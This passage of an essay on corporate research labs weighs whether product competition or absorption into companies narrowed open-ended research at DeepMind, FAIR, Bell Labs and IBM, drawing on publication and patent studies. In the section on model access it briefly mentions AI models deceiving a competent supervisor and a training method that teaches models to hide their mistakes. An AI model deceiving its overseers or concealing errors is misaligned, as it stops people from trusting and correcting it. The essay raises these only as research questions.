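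An older story from the same conversation shows what a company can add. Geoffrey Hinton had tried distillation, a way of transferring what a large model has learned to a smaller one, on a dataset small enough for his laptop. Oriol Vinyals, who worked on it with Hinton and Dean at Google Brain, recalled that they then trained 50 models on 300 million images and distilled them into one that was more accurate than any single model trained directly on the data. When they ran out of computing power, Dean got them more. Few universities could have provided that much. But Google Brain was a research team, and nobody in the story needed a product manager's approval. Researchers can benefit from a company's machines, data and engineers without losing control of what they study.

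### LeCun's case for a separate product group

In April 2025 Yann LeCun defended Meta's arrangement on almost the opposite grounds from Meijer's, that a company's product work can help open-ended research as long as another team does it. He told Goldman that having GenAI, the product group that had taken over the Llama models, let FAIR concentrate on what he called advanced machine intelligence, meaning systems that understand the world, reason, plan and learn as efficiently as people and animals. He doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence, so he gave up little he wanted to keep when another team took them over.

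This makes sense if the lab's budget and computing power are safe. A product group takes the urgent requests that would otherwise all go to the researchers, but it can always make a stronger claim to the same machines. Former employees told Goldman that FAIR was already losing out in the competition for computing power.

LeCun left Meta later that year. His departure suggests he no longer thought Meta was the best place for his long-term work, and it makes his April optimism harder to rely on. It doesn't prove the idea wrong, since Zuckerberg had by then placed FAIR under Meta Superintelligence Labs and the arrangement LeCun had praised was barely tried.

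### Access to the strongest models

The argument for doing safety research inside a product company is mainly that it gives researchers access to very capable models. Some behaviour that worries alignment researchers, such as deceiving a competent supervisor, may appear only in these models, and product companies build them because they can pay for them. Outsiders can usually question a commercial model and study its answers, but studying its internal workings requires the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Finding out why it behaves as it does may also require changing how the company trains it.

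Suppose a team suspects that a training method teaches models to hide their mistakes. The cleanest test is to train two models that differ only in that method and compare them. A university can do this with small models, but if the problem shows up only in the largest ones, perhaps a handful of companies can run the experiment. Delaney and colleagues surveyed the leading developers partly for this sort of reason. When Hassabis announced the merger in 2023, he too linked building AI "safely and responsibly" to greater speed, closer collaboration and more computing power, but he didn't discuss what safety researchers would gain. Greater speed gives them better models to study but less time before the next one.

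Working close to the product also gives researchers influence over it. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw before release can ask the product team to fix it, while an outsider may not find it until millions of people are using the model.

The access argument is convincing for experiments that depend on the strongest models, but much weaker for mathematical theory or early tests of an idea, where a small model will often do. It also supports putting researchers inside the company, but not having them report to its product leadership. A company could give a separate safety lab, or trusted outsiders, the same weights and a guaranteed share of its computers. If a product leader controls access instead, researchers may get the best models only if they work on the next release. That would help product-facing safety work but do very little for foundational alignment research.

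### Bigger problems now, exploration later

If integration is good for research, scientists who move closer to products should take on larger and more useful problems. Their lab may publish fewer papers, as Spector and colleagues accepted, but people elsewhere should use each one more. Those who think absorption narrows research also expect a shift towards language models, so such a shift wouldn't show which view is right. Citations might help to show this if each paper is compared with others on the same topic, since a mediocre paper on a fashionable subject can easily get more citations than a good one on robotics. Integrated labs should also run safety experiments that outsiders could not have run, and some of the results should change how the company trains its models.

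The other prediction is that open-ended research will come back. One former FAIR researcher told Goldman that the industry moves in cycles and was in a phase of "exploitation". Exploration would return "very soon", the researcher said, which was why companies kept their open-ended research teams. Under Cohen and Levinthal's theory, companies have good reason to keep such a team even when it earns nothing, because without one they may not recognise the next important idea. Lockout also means that a company that cuts too much of its research may be unable to restart it later.

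Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem*, report that research, as opposed to development, fell from 28 per cent of American corporate R&D spending in 1985 to less than 20 per cent in 2015. They think large companies came to rely on universities and start-ups instead, which is roughly the division of labour Meijer recommends. Thirty years is a long decline if the pattern is cyclical, although total research spending can grow even as its share falls, and individual labs may have recovered during that time.

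AI companies do not yet offer a fair test of the prediction, because competition among them has not eased. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026) quotes Hassabis calling the competition "ferocious", and reports that Alphabet expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on capital investment in 2026, about twice the previous year's amount. If competition eases, the first sign of a recovery should be companies giving computing power and permanent posts to projects that no product needs. Papers would follow a year or two later.

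## The view that competition, not reorganisation, drives the change

Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Meta has reorganised FAIR repeatedly while trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google. Any change in the two labs' publications since then could have come from the reorganisations or from the competition that prompted them. People who blame competition think the labs would have narrowed their topics and held back papers at about the same time even without reorganisation, because their owners had more to lose from helping rivals.

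Anthony Tyson made a similar argument about Bell Labs when he blamed its decline on the end of AT&T's monopoly. A company with few competitors loses little when outsiders read its papers. Tyson's argument has some support in American industrial history. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues found in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* that between the world wars, companies were especially likely to invest in research if they were large and operated in concentrated industries, where they could keep the benefits.

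### How corporate science shrank

In *Is the commercialisation of scientific research affecting the production of public knowledge?*, Tijssen (2004) found that the number of research articles published by companies worldwide fell substantially between 1996 and 2001. This could have happened because established companies published less or because companies that never published much took their place, and only the first would be evidence about existing labs.

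In *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (2018), Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi matched 452,297 papers from 1980 to 2006 to more than 4,000 listed American companies that did research and held at least one patent. The average number of papers per publishing company fell by about 60 per cent, while the average number of patents doubled. Newcomers that published little account for much of the fall. But companies already publishing in the early 1980s also went from about 19 papers a year to 14 over a decade, and most of the loss was in high-impact journals.

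Between 1992 and 2006, IBM's papers fell from 1,212 to 602 a year, while its patents rose from 853 to 3,626. No other company had bought IBM, but it had begun requiring its scientists to earn between a quarter and half of their performance points through patents, and had told its research units to become more commercial. These changes are also a form of absorption, which weakens IBM as an example of competition driving the change.

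Arora and colleagues also estimated how much investors valued the science, by relating companies' stock market value to their past papers. For companies with established research programmes, each paper was associated with about $900,000 of market value in the 1980s and $295,000 by the end of the 1990s. Managers who bought other companies seem to have made a similar judgement, since they paid more for companies with more papers in the earlier deals but almost no more in the later ones.

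The same study comes close to testing the effect of absorption by comparing what acquired companies' scientists published in the three years before and after each deal. Their publications hardly changed after deals made between 1985 and 1996, but fell by about a third after deals made between 1997 and 2004. If losing independence were enough to reduce publication, the earlier deals should have reduced it too. This is good evidence for the competition view, or at least for the idea that something outside the lab matters. However, Arora and colleagues did not compare these scientists with similar ones whose employers stayed independent, so part of the later fall may just be the general decline. Most of the acquired companies had also published only a few papers, which makes them a poor comparison for DeepMind.

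None of this shows that competition was the outside cause. *Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015), an earlier version of the study, linked the decline to globalisation and to companies concentrating on fewer businesses. The 2018 version lists these among several possible reasons, including impatient investors, but doesn't test them. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) found that inventions from universities and public institutes reduce companies' demand for their own research, so these inventions could shrink a lab even if no rival read its papers.

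### Less research or more secrecy

Larivière, Macaluso and colleagues (2018), in *Vanishing industries and the rising monopoly of universities in published research*, think that companies kept doing research but published less of it. They sorted the author addresses on 28 million papers from 1980 to 2014 into universities, industry, government and others, and divided the credit for each paper by fractional counting. Industry's share of engineering and technology papers fell from 25 to 3 per cent. In the United States, industry's total fell from more than 15,500 papers a year in the early 1990s to fewer than 9,900 in 2014. But companies' spending on basic research rose over the last ten years of the period, and their share of patents had been growing since the 1970s.

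Larivière and colleagues' counting method explains some of the fall. Companies wrote 21 per cent of their papers with universities in 1980 and 76 per cent in 2014, and fractional counting gives companies only part of the credit for these joint papers. Industry's share also falls when everybody else publishes more. Official American figures in *S&E Publications in Peer-Reviewed Journals* put that share at just below 9 per cent of articles in 1988 and about 6 per cent in 2005, a fall of a third. The number of articles with an industry author fell by only about a fifth between its peak in 1991 and its low in 2004. *Do Firms Publish?* (Camerani, Rotolo and Grassano, 2018) found that the sampled companies' output grew by 2.3 per cent a year between 2011 and 2015, though science as a whole grew faster.

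Arora and colleagues doubt that secrecy explains most of the decline. They would expect a secretive company to hide its applied work first, since competitors can use it soonest, but the papers that disappeared were mainly in high-impact journals, which tend to publish basic research. A company that still valued science but wanted to keep it secret should also have continued paying extra for other companies' scientists.

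These arguments are reasonable, but Arora and colleagues also note that business spending on research kept growing slowly after inflation. If spending rose a little while American industry's papers fell by about a third, companies were publishing less for each dollar of research. They may have withheld more, or new results may have become more expensive to find, and I suspect both contributed.

### What it costs to be read by rivals

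Anyone who blames competition has to show that companies publish less when rivals benefit from their research. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, looked for this effect in 800,000 papers from 3,807 American manufacturing companies between 1980 and 2015. They treated a patent's citation of a paper as a sign that the inventor had used the research. They counted citations from a company's own patents separately from those from its rivals' patents, and gave more weight to rivals whose business overlapped more with the company's.

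Companies published more when they used their own research and less when rivals used it, as the same economists had found in an earlier study, *Back to Basics*. A 10 per cent increase in citations by rivals went with about 0.8 per cent fewer papers. This probably understates the harm, because a promising field attracts both a company and its rivals. Arora and colleagues therefore used differences in research tax credits between American states, which affect how much rivals invent but not how promising the field is. This almost doubled the estimated fall, to about 1.5 per cent. By this estimate, one extra citation by a typical rival cancels out about 0.64 of a citation by the company itself. The earlier study had put the figure for an external citation at a quarter.

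A company can't easily keep the research it needs while dropping the research that helps others. Papers cited in a company's own patents received 1.1 external citations on average, compared with 0.1 for its other papers.

Rivals also seem to react faster than they used to. Arora and colleagues quote Odlyzko, a former Bell Labs researcher, who contrasted xerography with high-temperature superconductivity. When Xerox began selling machines based on xerography around 1950, hardly anyone else was interested, so the company could patent a range of related techniques. When IBM scientists in Zurich announced high-temperature superconductivity in 1987, groups elsewhere, including one at Bell Labs, made important further discoveries within weeks.

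Between 1985 and 2015, rivals' tendency to cite corporate papers rose by about 350 per cent, and companies' tendency to cite their own rose by about 150 per cent. Arora and colleagues calculate that the two changes together could account for up to 40 per cent of the fall in corporate publications. They multiplied each percentage by its estimated effect:

(350 × 0.146) − (150 × 0.083) ≈ 39.

This shortcut works for small changes but exaggerates large ones. Rivals' citations grew to 4.5 times their earlier level and internal citations to 2.5 times, so the same estimates give:

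4.5^(−0.146) × 2.5^(0.083) ≈ 0.87.

That is a fall of about 13 per cent. Papers per dollar of sales fell by about 60 per cent, so on this calculation rivals' growing use of research explains roughly a fifth of the decline, leaving room for other causes.

Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved cause and effect. They note that many American markets have become more concentrated, which should have made the leading companies less worried about rivals. They suggest this may not have happened because market leaders now lose their position sooner or because knowledge travels faster. In the published version, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), they add that companies will probably shift spending away from research as they become more sensitive to rivals using it.

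### Withholding a result or abandoning the research

In the model behind these estimates, a company decides how much research to do and some of it reaches rivals automatically. Real companies can also do the research and keep quiet. Suppose that a result is worth 10 to its owner, costs 6 to produce, and costs the owner another 5 if rivals read it. The owner has three options:

- publish: 10 − 6 − 5 = −1
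- keep the result secret: 10 − 6 = 4
- do no research: 0

A company would abandon the project if it had to publish the result, but would continue if it could keep the result secret. If competition makes it more harmful for rivals to read a company's papers, the company should therefore stop publishing before it stops doing research. In this example, it gives up the research only when the result is worth less than the 6 it costs, perhaps because competitors have taken some of the profits.

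In the example so far, the company has no reason to publish. In practice, publishing helps it recruit. If this benefit is worth *r*, publishing yields *r* − 1, which is better than doing no research if *r* is above 1, but better than secrecy only if *r* is above 5. The value of the result and the cost of producing it are the same whether the company publishes or keeps the result secret, so it should publish whenever the recruiting benefit exceeds the harm from rivals.

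Stern's data on biologists give a rough idea of *r*. If the whole cost of 6 is salaries, and scientists accept 20 per cent less in return for being allowed to publish, *r* is 1.2. Publishing then earns 0.2, while secrecy still earns 4. For *r* to reach 5, publishing would have to attract people whom the company could not otherwise hire at any sensible salary, which is possible in a field with very few experts.

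With a recruiting value of 3 and a production cost of 6 throughout, the company's choices change as competition increases:

| Situation | Value of the result | Cost if rivals read it | Profit if published | Profit if secret | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak competition | 10 | 2 | 5 | 4 | Publish |
| Strong competition | 10 | 5 | 2 | 4 | Withhold |
| Strong competition and falling profits | 5 | 5 | −3 | −1 | Abandon |

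Secrecy will be less profitable if the result leaks. Researchers who join a rival take what they know with them, so their old employer suffers some of the harm of publishing without the recruiting benefit.

### Why AI companies published so much

While companies were publishing less in many other fields, they published much more in AI. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences. They treated 2012 as a turning point because a deep learning system's success in that year's ImageNet image-recognition contest surprised researchers. They used conferences in areas that deep learning had barely touched, such as software engineering, to estimate how publishing would have changed without that success. Large technology companies published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than predicted, a large increase given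 that they averaged only 23 a year at each computer science conference. The top 50 universities published 40 more than predicted, while those ranked between 201 and 300 published 14 fewer.

The same surge is hard to see in Larivière and colleagues' data. They report that Google published more papers than it filed patents until 2009 but had ten times as many patents as papers in 2014, which makes it look very secretive. But they counted only articles, notes and reviews, and Färber and Tampakis (2023) point out in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* that AI researchers often prefer conferences. The count could have missed a great deal of work that Google's researchers published.

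Ahmed and Wahed attribute the growth to companies' computing power, data and ability to hire scarce experts. They cite a study showing that large companies recruited 180 academics from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Färber and Tampakis discuss a related explanation by Hartmann and Henkel, who think companies do fundamental AI research mainly because data are so important to their business.

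These are good reasons to do research, but they don't fully explain why companies published it. The example above suggests that they published because it was very valuable for recruitment and did them little harm. Many of the best people were academics who expected to publish. A start-up that read Google's papers still lacked Google's data and machines, and Google and Facebook made most of their money from advertising, which a competitor's better image classifier hardly threatened. Google Brain, DeepMind and FAIR had quite different relationships with their owners in those years, yet all three published a lot, which fits the competition view well.

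ChatGPT probably gave companies more reason to withhold research. People pay for language models, and a paper on how to train one can help competitors that already have the machines and data to use it. DeepMind's embargo on some generative AI papers is consistent with this explanation. But the main publication counts stop too early to show whether the AI exception has ended. Cottier and colleagues' data run only to 1 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, and many papers from those months would have reported work that began before it.

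Even a complete count of publications could mislead, because companies have little reason to hide everything. Google, for example, has no obvious reason to withhold its method for mapping neurons in brain tissue. If open publication has ended, it probably ended first for research on how to build the strongest language models, and it may never end for topics that no competitor can turn into a product.

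### Telling competition and absorption apart

If competition is the cause, rival labs should become more secretive at about the same time, whether or not their owners have reorganised them. Economists would test this with a difference-in-differences analysis, comparing the change in absorbed labs with the change in other labs over the same period. Suppose absorbed labs publish 30 per cent fewer papers after 2023 and other labs publish 25 per cent fewer. Absorption could then explain about 5 percentage points of the fall, and something common to all the labs would explain the rest.

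This view is hard to test because it is difficult to find a lab that faces the same competition but is unaffected by absorption. OpenAI's transparency score has fallen although no larger company bought it, which seems to support the competition view. But OpenAI has become a product company, so its researchers may have lost control to product leaders without an acquisition.

Research should also shrink when profits do, because a company with less money abandons projects it would otherwise have kept secret. Bell Labs after Lucent's collapse is the obvious case to examine. The pandemic provides weaker evidence. Times Higher Education's *Published corporate research 'more reliant' on academics* (2021) reports that papers with a corporate author fell by 7 per cent in 2020, to about 126,000, while universities published more. Companies may have been saving money, but the pandemic disrupted too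 much else for this to be a clean test. If Google and Meta cut open-ended research while their profits were high, falling profits could not explain the cuts, although competition might still explain why they withheld papers.

Competition and absorption may also work together. In the example, the company's products lose 5 when the paper is read, while a research director gains 3 from being able to hire better people. A director who controls publication and cares mainly about the lab would therefore publish, but a product leader would not, because the company as a whole would lose 2 compared with keeping the result secret. If the loss from being read were only 2, both would publish.

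If this view is right, absorbed and independent labs should behave similarly while competition is weak and diverge once it becomes strong. The acquisitions that Arora and colleagues studied fit this pattern, if competition did increase in the late 1990s. Buyers before 1997 presumably had as much power over their new scientists as later buyers did, but less reason to use it.

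## How long open-ended research lasted at Bell Labs

Among the corporate labs, Bell Labs has the longest record after a reorganisation. The US government broke up its owner, AT&T, in 1984, and journalists, economists and former staff have counted its scientists ever since. If losing a protected position ends open-ended research, their counts should show how quickly.

### Research paid for by telephone bills

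Before the break-up, the Bell System, AT&T's group of companies, had more than a million employees, over 85 per cent of local telephone service and 82 per cent of the telephone equipment market (Watzinger and Schnitzer, *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, 2022). Most of its local telephone companies paid Bell Labs a levy on their service revenue, with the approval of state regulators (National Research Council, *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research*, 2006). John Rowell, a former Bell Labs physicist, called this "a tax on telephone bills" (American Institute of Physics, *Bell Labs Reorganizes Research for More Competitive Environment*, 1991). Customers could not switch to another supplier, so the money arrived every year, and AT&T's management separated the scientists from the companies that paid.

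The monopoly also meant that AT&T lost little by publishing. An earlier antitrust settlement had barred AT&T from any business except telecommunications and made it license its existing patents freely. If an electronics company built something on a Bell Labs paper, AT&T usually lost no sales that it could have made itself. But managers could still withhold research that they thought would hurt the telephone business. Clarence Hickman developed an answering machine at Bell Labs in 1934, and AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared that people would telephone less if a machine might record them.

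The monopoly may get too much credit for the research. Riordan (2010), in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, attributes the golden age of industrial labs in the 1950s and 1960s partly to the Cold War and military funding. Anderson and Butler, in *Industrial R&D in transition*, found that many other companies had also paid for a central lab through a "tax" on their business divisions, and that research increasingly came under attack in the 1980s as competition grew. Since those companies had no telephone monopoly to lose, Bell Labs might have faced similar pressure even if the government had left AT&T alone.

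### Seven years of steady staffing

In April 1984, three months after the break-up took effect, the moderator of an MIT seminar said many people feared it would end the lab, according to notes in *Research at Bell* (MIT Research Program on Communications Policy, 1984). The seven new regional telephone companies set up their own joint lab, Bellcore. In *Bell system R&D activities*, Noll (1987) found no major change in staffing or funding.

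The research area of Bell Labs, which was separate from development, had about 1,200 scientists in both 1984 and 1991. The American Institute of Physics reported that the research area still received about 10 per cent of the lab's budget, which had grown from $1.6 billion in 1981 to $2.9 billion in 1991. If the share was 10 per cent in both years, research funding rose by 81 per cent, from $160 million to $290 million. American consumer prices rose by about half over the same period, so research funding grew by roughly a fifth after inflation.

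Some researchers barely noticed the break-up. Norman Wilson, who joined the computing research group in 1984, recalled in a mailing-list post, *AT&T Research* (2020), that morale was good and managers encouraged people to work on whatever interested them. He admitted that he might not see what had been lost because he had not been there earlier.

Bell Labs may have become less open before it lost staff. Noll thought that competition might make the lab more secretive, and by 1991 Richard Howard, who ran its silicon electronics research, said that it "aggressively protects its intellectual property". AT&T had more or less given away the transistor, partly to avoid antitrust action, and did not plan to do anything similar again. This fits the prediction that competition makes a company guard its results before it cuts its research. However, a company can also protect a result by patenting it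 before publishing it, so Howard's remark doesn't prove that the lab held back papers.

### The turn to business goals

The larger change came in 1990, soon after AT&T divided itself into business units. In July, Arno Penzias, the Nobel Prize winner who had run research for about a decade, told the staff that the era of university-style research was over. He said he wanted to restore the climate that had created the transistor. The business units became the researchers' "customers". Each of the 15 laboratory directors became the contact for one unit and was accountable for progress towards the company's goals. Managers expected to reverse the split of basic research funding over about five years, from 60 per cent physical sciences and 40 per cent software to 40 and 60. Under this plan, physics would lose 15 to 20 per cent of its budget and staff.

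The reorganisation only partly absorbed the lab. Business units gained influence over research topics, but AT&T still paid for at least 90 per cent of the research from its general funds. One physicist called it a "damp squib". Others started looking for jobs elsewhere, and the University of Illinois received a flood of applications.

In 1984 Kumar Patel, who ran the materials division, mocked the idea that the lab was becoming more applied. He said that people who thought so were better than he was at "measuring second and third derivatives". In 1991 he conceded, "I can measure a derivative now." He thought that being good science was no longer enough to make research acceptable, although researchers could still follow their own instincts once the lab had chosen a topic. He also doubted that business units made good customers, because when he asked what they needed, they told him what they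 wanted, which usually reflected yesterday's needs.

Business units would not have ordered Linn Mollenauer's early work on solitons, pulses of light that keep their shape as they travel along an optical fibre. He studied them for about ten years. Undersea cables didn't need them at first, because equipment every 80 to 100 kilometres converted the light into an electrical signal, cleaned it up and sent it on. Then British researchers invented an amplifier that could boost the light directly. Because the signal would no longer be cleaned along the way, distortion would build up across an ocean, and solitons offered a practical solution. AT&T's development staff became very interested in Mollenauer's results.

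Around 1998, an article in MIT Technology Review presented the same changes as a renaissance. About half the researchers had worked on joint projects with business units, and these projects had led to new fibre-optic products, a low-power signal-processing chip and internet switches. About 1,300 of the lab's 24,000 staff were researchers, slightly more than in 1991. Its Physical Research Laboratory, which did most of the long-range physics, had grown from about 120 people to 140, and nearly half of their work was aimed more than 20 years ahead. Alan Gelperin was still studying how slugs remember smells, but had also helped to build an electronic nose that could tell broccoli from lettuce at a supermarket checkout.

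Critics, many of them from the lab's own staff, thought the demand for relevance would make Bell Labs miss the next great discovery. So many researchers had left for the University of California, Santa Barbara, that their old colleagues called it Bell Labs West.

In 2007, Anthony Tyson dated the lab's decline from the break-up. But in the late 1990s he had told MIT Technology Review that the conditions for discovery might be better than at any time since the 1950s, because it helped to be "immersed in the needs of the corporation". He may have been more careful while AT&T's successor was paying him, or the later collapse may have coloured his memory of the 1990s. Either way, his 2007 remark is weak evidence that research declined soon after 1984.

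Headcounts are not much better as a guide to what researchers worked on. The National Research Council cites Noll's figures for all the companies descended from the Bell System, where the number of researchers rose from 1,200 in 1981 to about 1,920 in 1997. Yet by 2006, people inside and outside these companies' labs told the council that 80 to 90 per cent of the work focused on short-term innovation. The council had to rely on such impressions because companies do not publish their internal decisions about research.

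### Lucent's collapse

When AT&T spun off Lucent in 1996, about a quarter of the researchers stayed with AT&T. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that about 1,500 scientists worked in basic research shortly before the split. Losing a quarter would have left 1,125. The lab had 1,300 researchers around 1998, so it seems to have grown again under Lucent, unless the publications that reported the two figures counted different people. Lucent's chairman located his headquarters inside the lab and included the lab's name in the company slogan.

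Then the market for telecommunications equipment crashed. By October 2001 Bell Labs had about 600 researchers, half as many as in 1999, according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks* (2001). Some of the others were doing similar work elsewhere. Agere, the components business that Lucent was spinning off, employed 275 former Bell Labs scientists, and another 50 people had left with the optical fibre business, which Lucent had sold. If the 1999 figure included all of them, these transfers account for just over half of the fall. But Agere soon laid off about a third of its workforce, and the researchers who stayed at Bell Labs lost useful colleagues. Philip Platzman, a theoretical physicist, complained that there was now practically nobody down the hall to discuss his ideas about fibre optics with.

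The way Lucent funded research made such a fall likely. The National Research Council reports that it gave Bell Labs roughly 1 per cent of its revenue. In the 2002 financial year, Lucent cut all research and development spending by 34 per cent to $2.3 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Bell Labs struggles to regain its glory*, although this spending rose from 16 to 19 per cent of revenue. Those figures imply the following revenue, in billions of dollars:

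- 2001: (2.3 ÷ 0.66) ÷ 0.16 ≈ 22
- 2002: 2.3 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 12

One per cent of revenue would thus have fallen from about $220 million to $120 million in a year, even if everyone at Lucent had stayed as keen on research. The old levy on telephone service was also a share of revenue, but a telephone monopoly's revenue was far less likely to drop by almost half.

In August 2008, *Nature* reported that only four scientists were left in Bell Labs' fundamental physics department, according to Laser Focus World's *Staff says Bell Labs has ended basic physics research* (2008). Lucent had by then merged with Alcatel, and the combined company disputed that basic research had ended. Gee Rittenhouse, its vice-president of research, said that fundamental work had moved to mathematics, computer science, networking and wireless. He also told Feder (2008), in *The bell tolls for Bell Labs*, that some 20 per cent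 of the 850 staff, or about 170 people, did "undirected research". Both accounts could be right, because the count of four covered only fundamental physics. But Rittenhouse's figure depends on what the company meant by "undirected", and Feder found that the lab's research was by then closely aligned with the business.

| Year | Group | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | Physical sciences research | 300–400 | Physics Today |
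| 1991 | Whole research area | about 1,200 | American Institute of Physics |
| About 1998 | Whole research area | about 1,300 | MIT Technology Review |
| 2001 | Whole research area | about 600 | Physics Today |
| 2001 | Basic research in the physical sciences | about 60 | Physics Today |
| Early 2007 | Remaining physical sciences team | about 100 | Physics Today |
| 2008 | Fundamental physics department | 4 | Laser Focus World |
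| 2008 | "Undirected" research in any field | about 170 | Feder |

A looser definition probably explains the apparent growth in physical scientists between 2001 and 2007 and part of the drop to four. The long decline in physics is still clear. Dick Slusher, who spent 41 years at the lab, told Feder that for 30 of them the rule was "Do good physics". After that, researchers had to see whether they could help the company, and later they had to find outside funding. Slusher had left by 2008, so by his account the old rule ended by 1997.

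Nokia took over Bell Labs in 2016, according to the archived profile *Nokia Bell Labs*, and has kept the name. By 2026, Nokia was the lab's fourth owner in about thirty years. The physics research that had made Bell Labs famous had almost disappeared before Nokia took over.

### Missing publication counts

None of the available publication counts separates Bell Labs from its parent company by year or by field. Arora and colleagues assigned papers to the parent in their 2018 study, so the lab's papers are counted with those from the rest of AT&T or Lucent. *S&E Publications in Peer-Reviewed Journals* reports that American companies' articles in basic physics journals fell from nearly 1,000 in 1988 to about 300 in 2005, mostly because a few large corporations restructured. Bell Labs presumably accounted for a large part of this decline, but the figures do not identify individual companies.

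The closest thing to an annual series for the lab is a bibliography of Bell's house journal on Netlib, an online library of mathematical software. It has 186 entries for 1983, 104 for 1984 and only 27 for 1989. This 85 per cent fall is a misleading measure of the lab's output, because the lab had about as many scientists after the break-up as before, and they could publish in any physics or computing journal.

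Judging by citations, the lab's published physics remained influential well into the 1990s. MIT Technology Review cites a ranking of high-impact papers in the physical sciences that put Bell Labs first in the world from 1990 to 1997, with nearly 19,000 citations to IBM's 13,020. In materials science, Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports a ranking for 1990 to 1994 that put Bell Labs third with 1,095 citations, behind IBM and the University of California, Santa Barbara, where so many Bell Labs researchers had gone. The materials ranking covered only papers published since 1990, so it reflected recent work, though some of the experiments must have begun before Penzias's reorganisation.

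Even in communications, its own field, Lucent had only six of the 1,352 papers that the National Research Council counted at two major conferences in 2005. Industry's share of papers in a leading communications journal fell from about 70 per cent in 1970 to 7 per cent in 2003. The council thought companies were doing less long-term research, but a reviewer pointed out that they might instead be recording more of their results in patents and technical standards.

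### What the break-up did to invention

Patents give a more complete annual record than papers. Watzinger and Schnitzer used them in a difference-in-differences study of the break-up's effect on American invention. They treated a technology group in the patent classification as affected if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974. They then compared the affected groups with others in the same subclass, such as the transmission of digital information. This gave them 232 affected groups and 6,144 unaffected ones, in 75 subclasses. In simplified form, they estimated:

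patents = β₁ × (affected, 1974–80) + β₂ × (affected, 1982–90) + subclass-and-year effects + error.

Both coefficients measure a difference relative to 1981, the year before AT&T agreed to the break-up. β₁, which tests whether the affected groups were already growing faster or slower than the others, was close to zero, at −1.0. β₂, which measures the change afterwards, was 14.2 extra patents per subclass each year, an increase of 19 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 31 per cent). Across all 75 subclasses, that makes 1,065 extra patents a year.

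The increase came from companies outside the Bell System. To estimate what happened to Bell itself, Watzinger and Schnitzer built a "synthetic" Bell, a weighted average of companies whose patenting had followed a similar path until 1981. It was 49 per cent IBM, 40 per cent Kodak and 11 per cent General Electric. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this average, a drop equal to 24 per cent of Bell's earlier output. But they filed about 16 more high-impact patents a year (those in the top tenth of their field by citations) than a second average with different weights, a rise of 37 per cent. In a later summary, *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T*, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2023) claim only that the number of important patents did not fall.

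The break-up seems to have been good for invention overall. Patents filed afterwards covered a wider range of approaches and relied less on Bell's earlier work. Telecommunications companies outside the Bell System also raised their research and development spending from about 4 to 6 per cent of sales, so their increase in patents did not come simply from patenting more of the same work.

The study is less informative about open-ended research at Bell Labs. The data stop in 1990, just as Penzias began his reorganisation, and they combine AT&T with Bellcore and the regional telephone companies. IBM's patent targets for its scientists, introduced in 1989, may have raised the synthetic Bell's total in the last two years and made the real Bell look worse. Above all, a company can file more valuable patents while it gives up research that would never have led to a patent.

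### Which account fits the dates

Bell Labs' staffing and funding stayed steady in the 1980s despite the government's break-up of AT&T, which suggests that a major reorganisation does not always end open-ended research quickly. But the break-up did not give product managers control of the lab. AT&T's new business units and Penzias's reorganisation moved towards giving them control, and managers began shifting money from physics to software almost at once. The absorption account therefore fits the change in topics fairly well if absorption is dated from 1990. It does not explain why the lab had slightly more researchers in 1998 than in 1991.

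The citations and new products of the 1990s support the view that research gains from being close to products. Bell Labs does not fit the related idea that a useful lab has a safer budget. It was probably never more useful to its owner than under Lucent, which then lost half of the lab's researchers in two years.

Competition and financial pressure fit the overall timing best. AT&T faced serious rivals from 1984, reorganised its research to suit a competitive market in 1990, and passed most of the lab to a company whose revenue later collapsed. IBM's record is similar, although the company was never broken up. By Arora and colleagues' count, IBM's papers doubled between 1981 and 1992, then began a long decline. It was often product managers who acted on this pressure, so the effects of competition and absorption are hard to separate at Bell Labs.

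Bellcore is a clearer example because seven telephone companies owned it jointly. As they began to compete with one another, they became less willing to use a lab whose results they all shared, and this contributed to their decision to sell it, according to The Scientist's *Bellcore May Find New Life After Sale*. AT&T had a similar complaint, that other companies benefited from research it paid for. In *The future of AT&T Bell Labs and telecommunications research*, Noll (1991) argued that it was no longer fair for one company to pay for most of the industry's research, and proposed a national institute funded by a tax on every telephone company.

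Bell Labs is a poor guide to how AI labs will lose their freedom, if they do. It lost a monopoly and later most of its money, whereas Google and Meta began competing with other AI developers and increased their spending on AI enormously. Their researchers are more likely to lose funding to other projects than to see the money run out. The 1990 reorganisation is a closer parallel than the collapse of 2001, because Penzias changed the research topics when the research budget was larger than ever.

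AI labs will probably also change faster. In 1991 few people expected Bell Labs' basic researchers to leave in large numbers, because universities and other companies had few jobs for them. An AI researcher who dislikes a reorganisation can often join a competitor within weeks, and a company can move computing power to another project even faster.

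## Whether a separate research division protects the agenda

Bell Labs kept its name through four owners but lost most of its physics research, though its owners also ran short of money. Microsoft Research and the DeepMind of 2014 to 2023 are better tests of whether a separate organisation can protect open-ended research by itself, because each kept its own name, managers and scientific reputation while Microsoft and Google grew richer.

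### The terms at Microsoft Research

Microsoft founded the lab in 1991 and hired Richard Rashid, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, to run it. Rashid wanted the lab to advance the state of the art in computing, move good ideas quickly into Microsoft's products, and make sure those products had a future. He ran it much like a university department, with a policy of open publication, and researchers sent their work to the same conferences and journals as professors. When Igor Tsyganskiy took over the lab in March 2026, he still mentioned academic publications alongside products as places where its advances had ended up, according to GeekWire.

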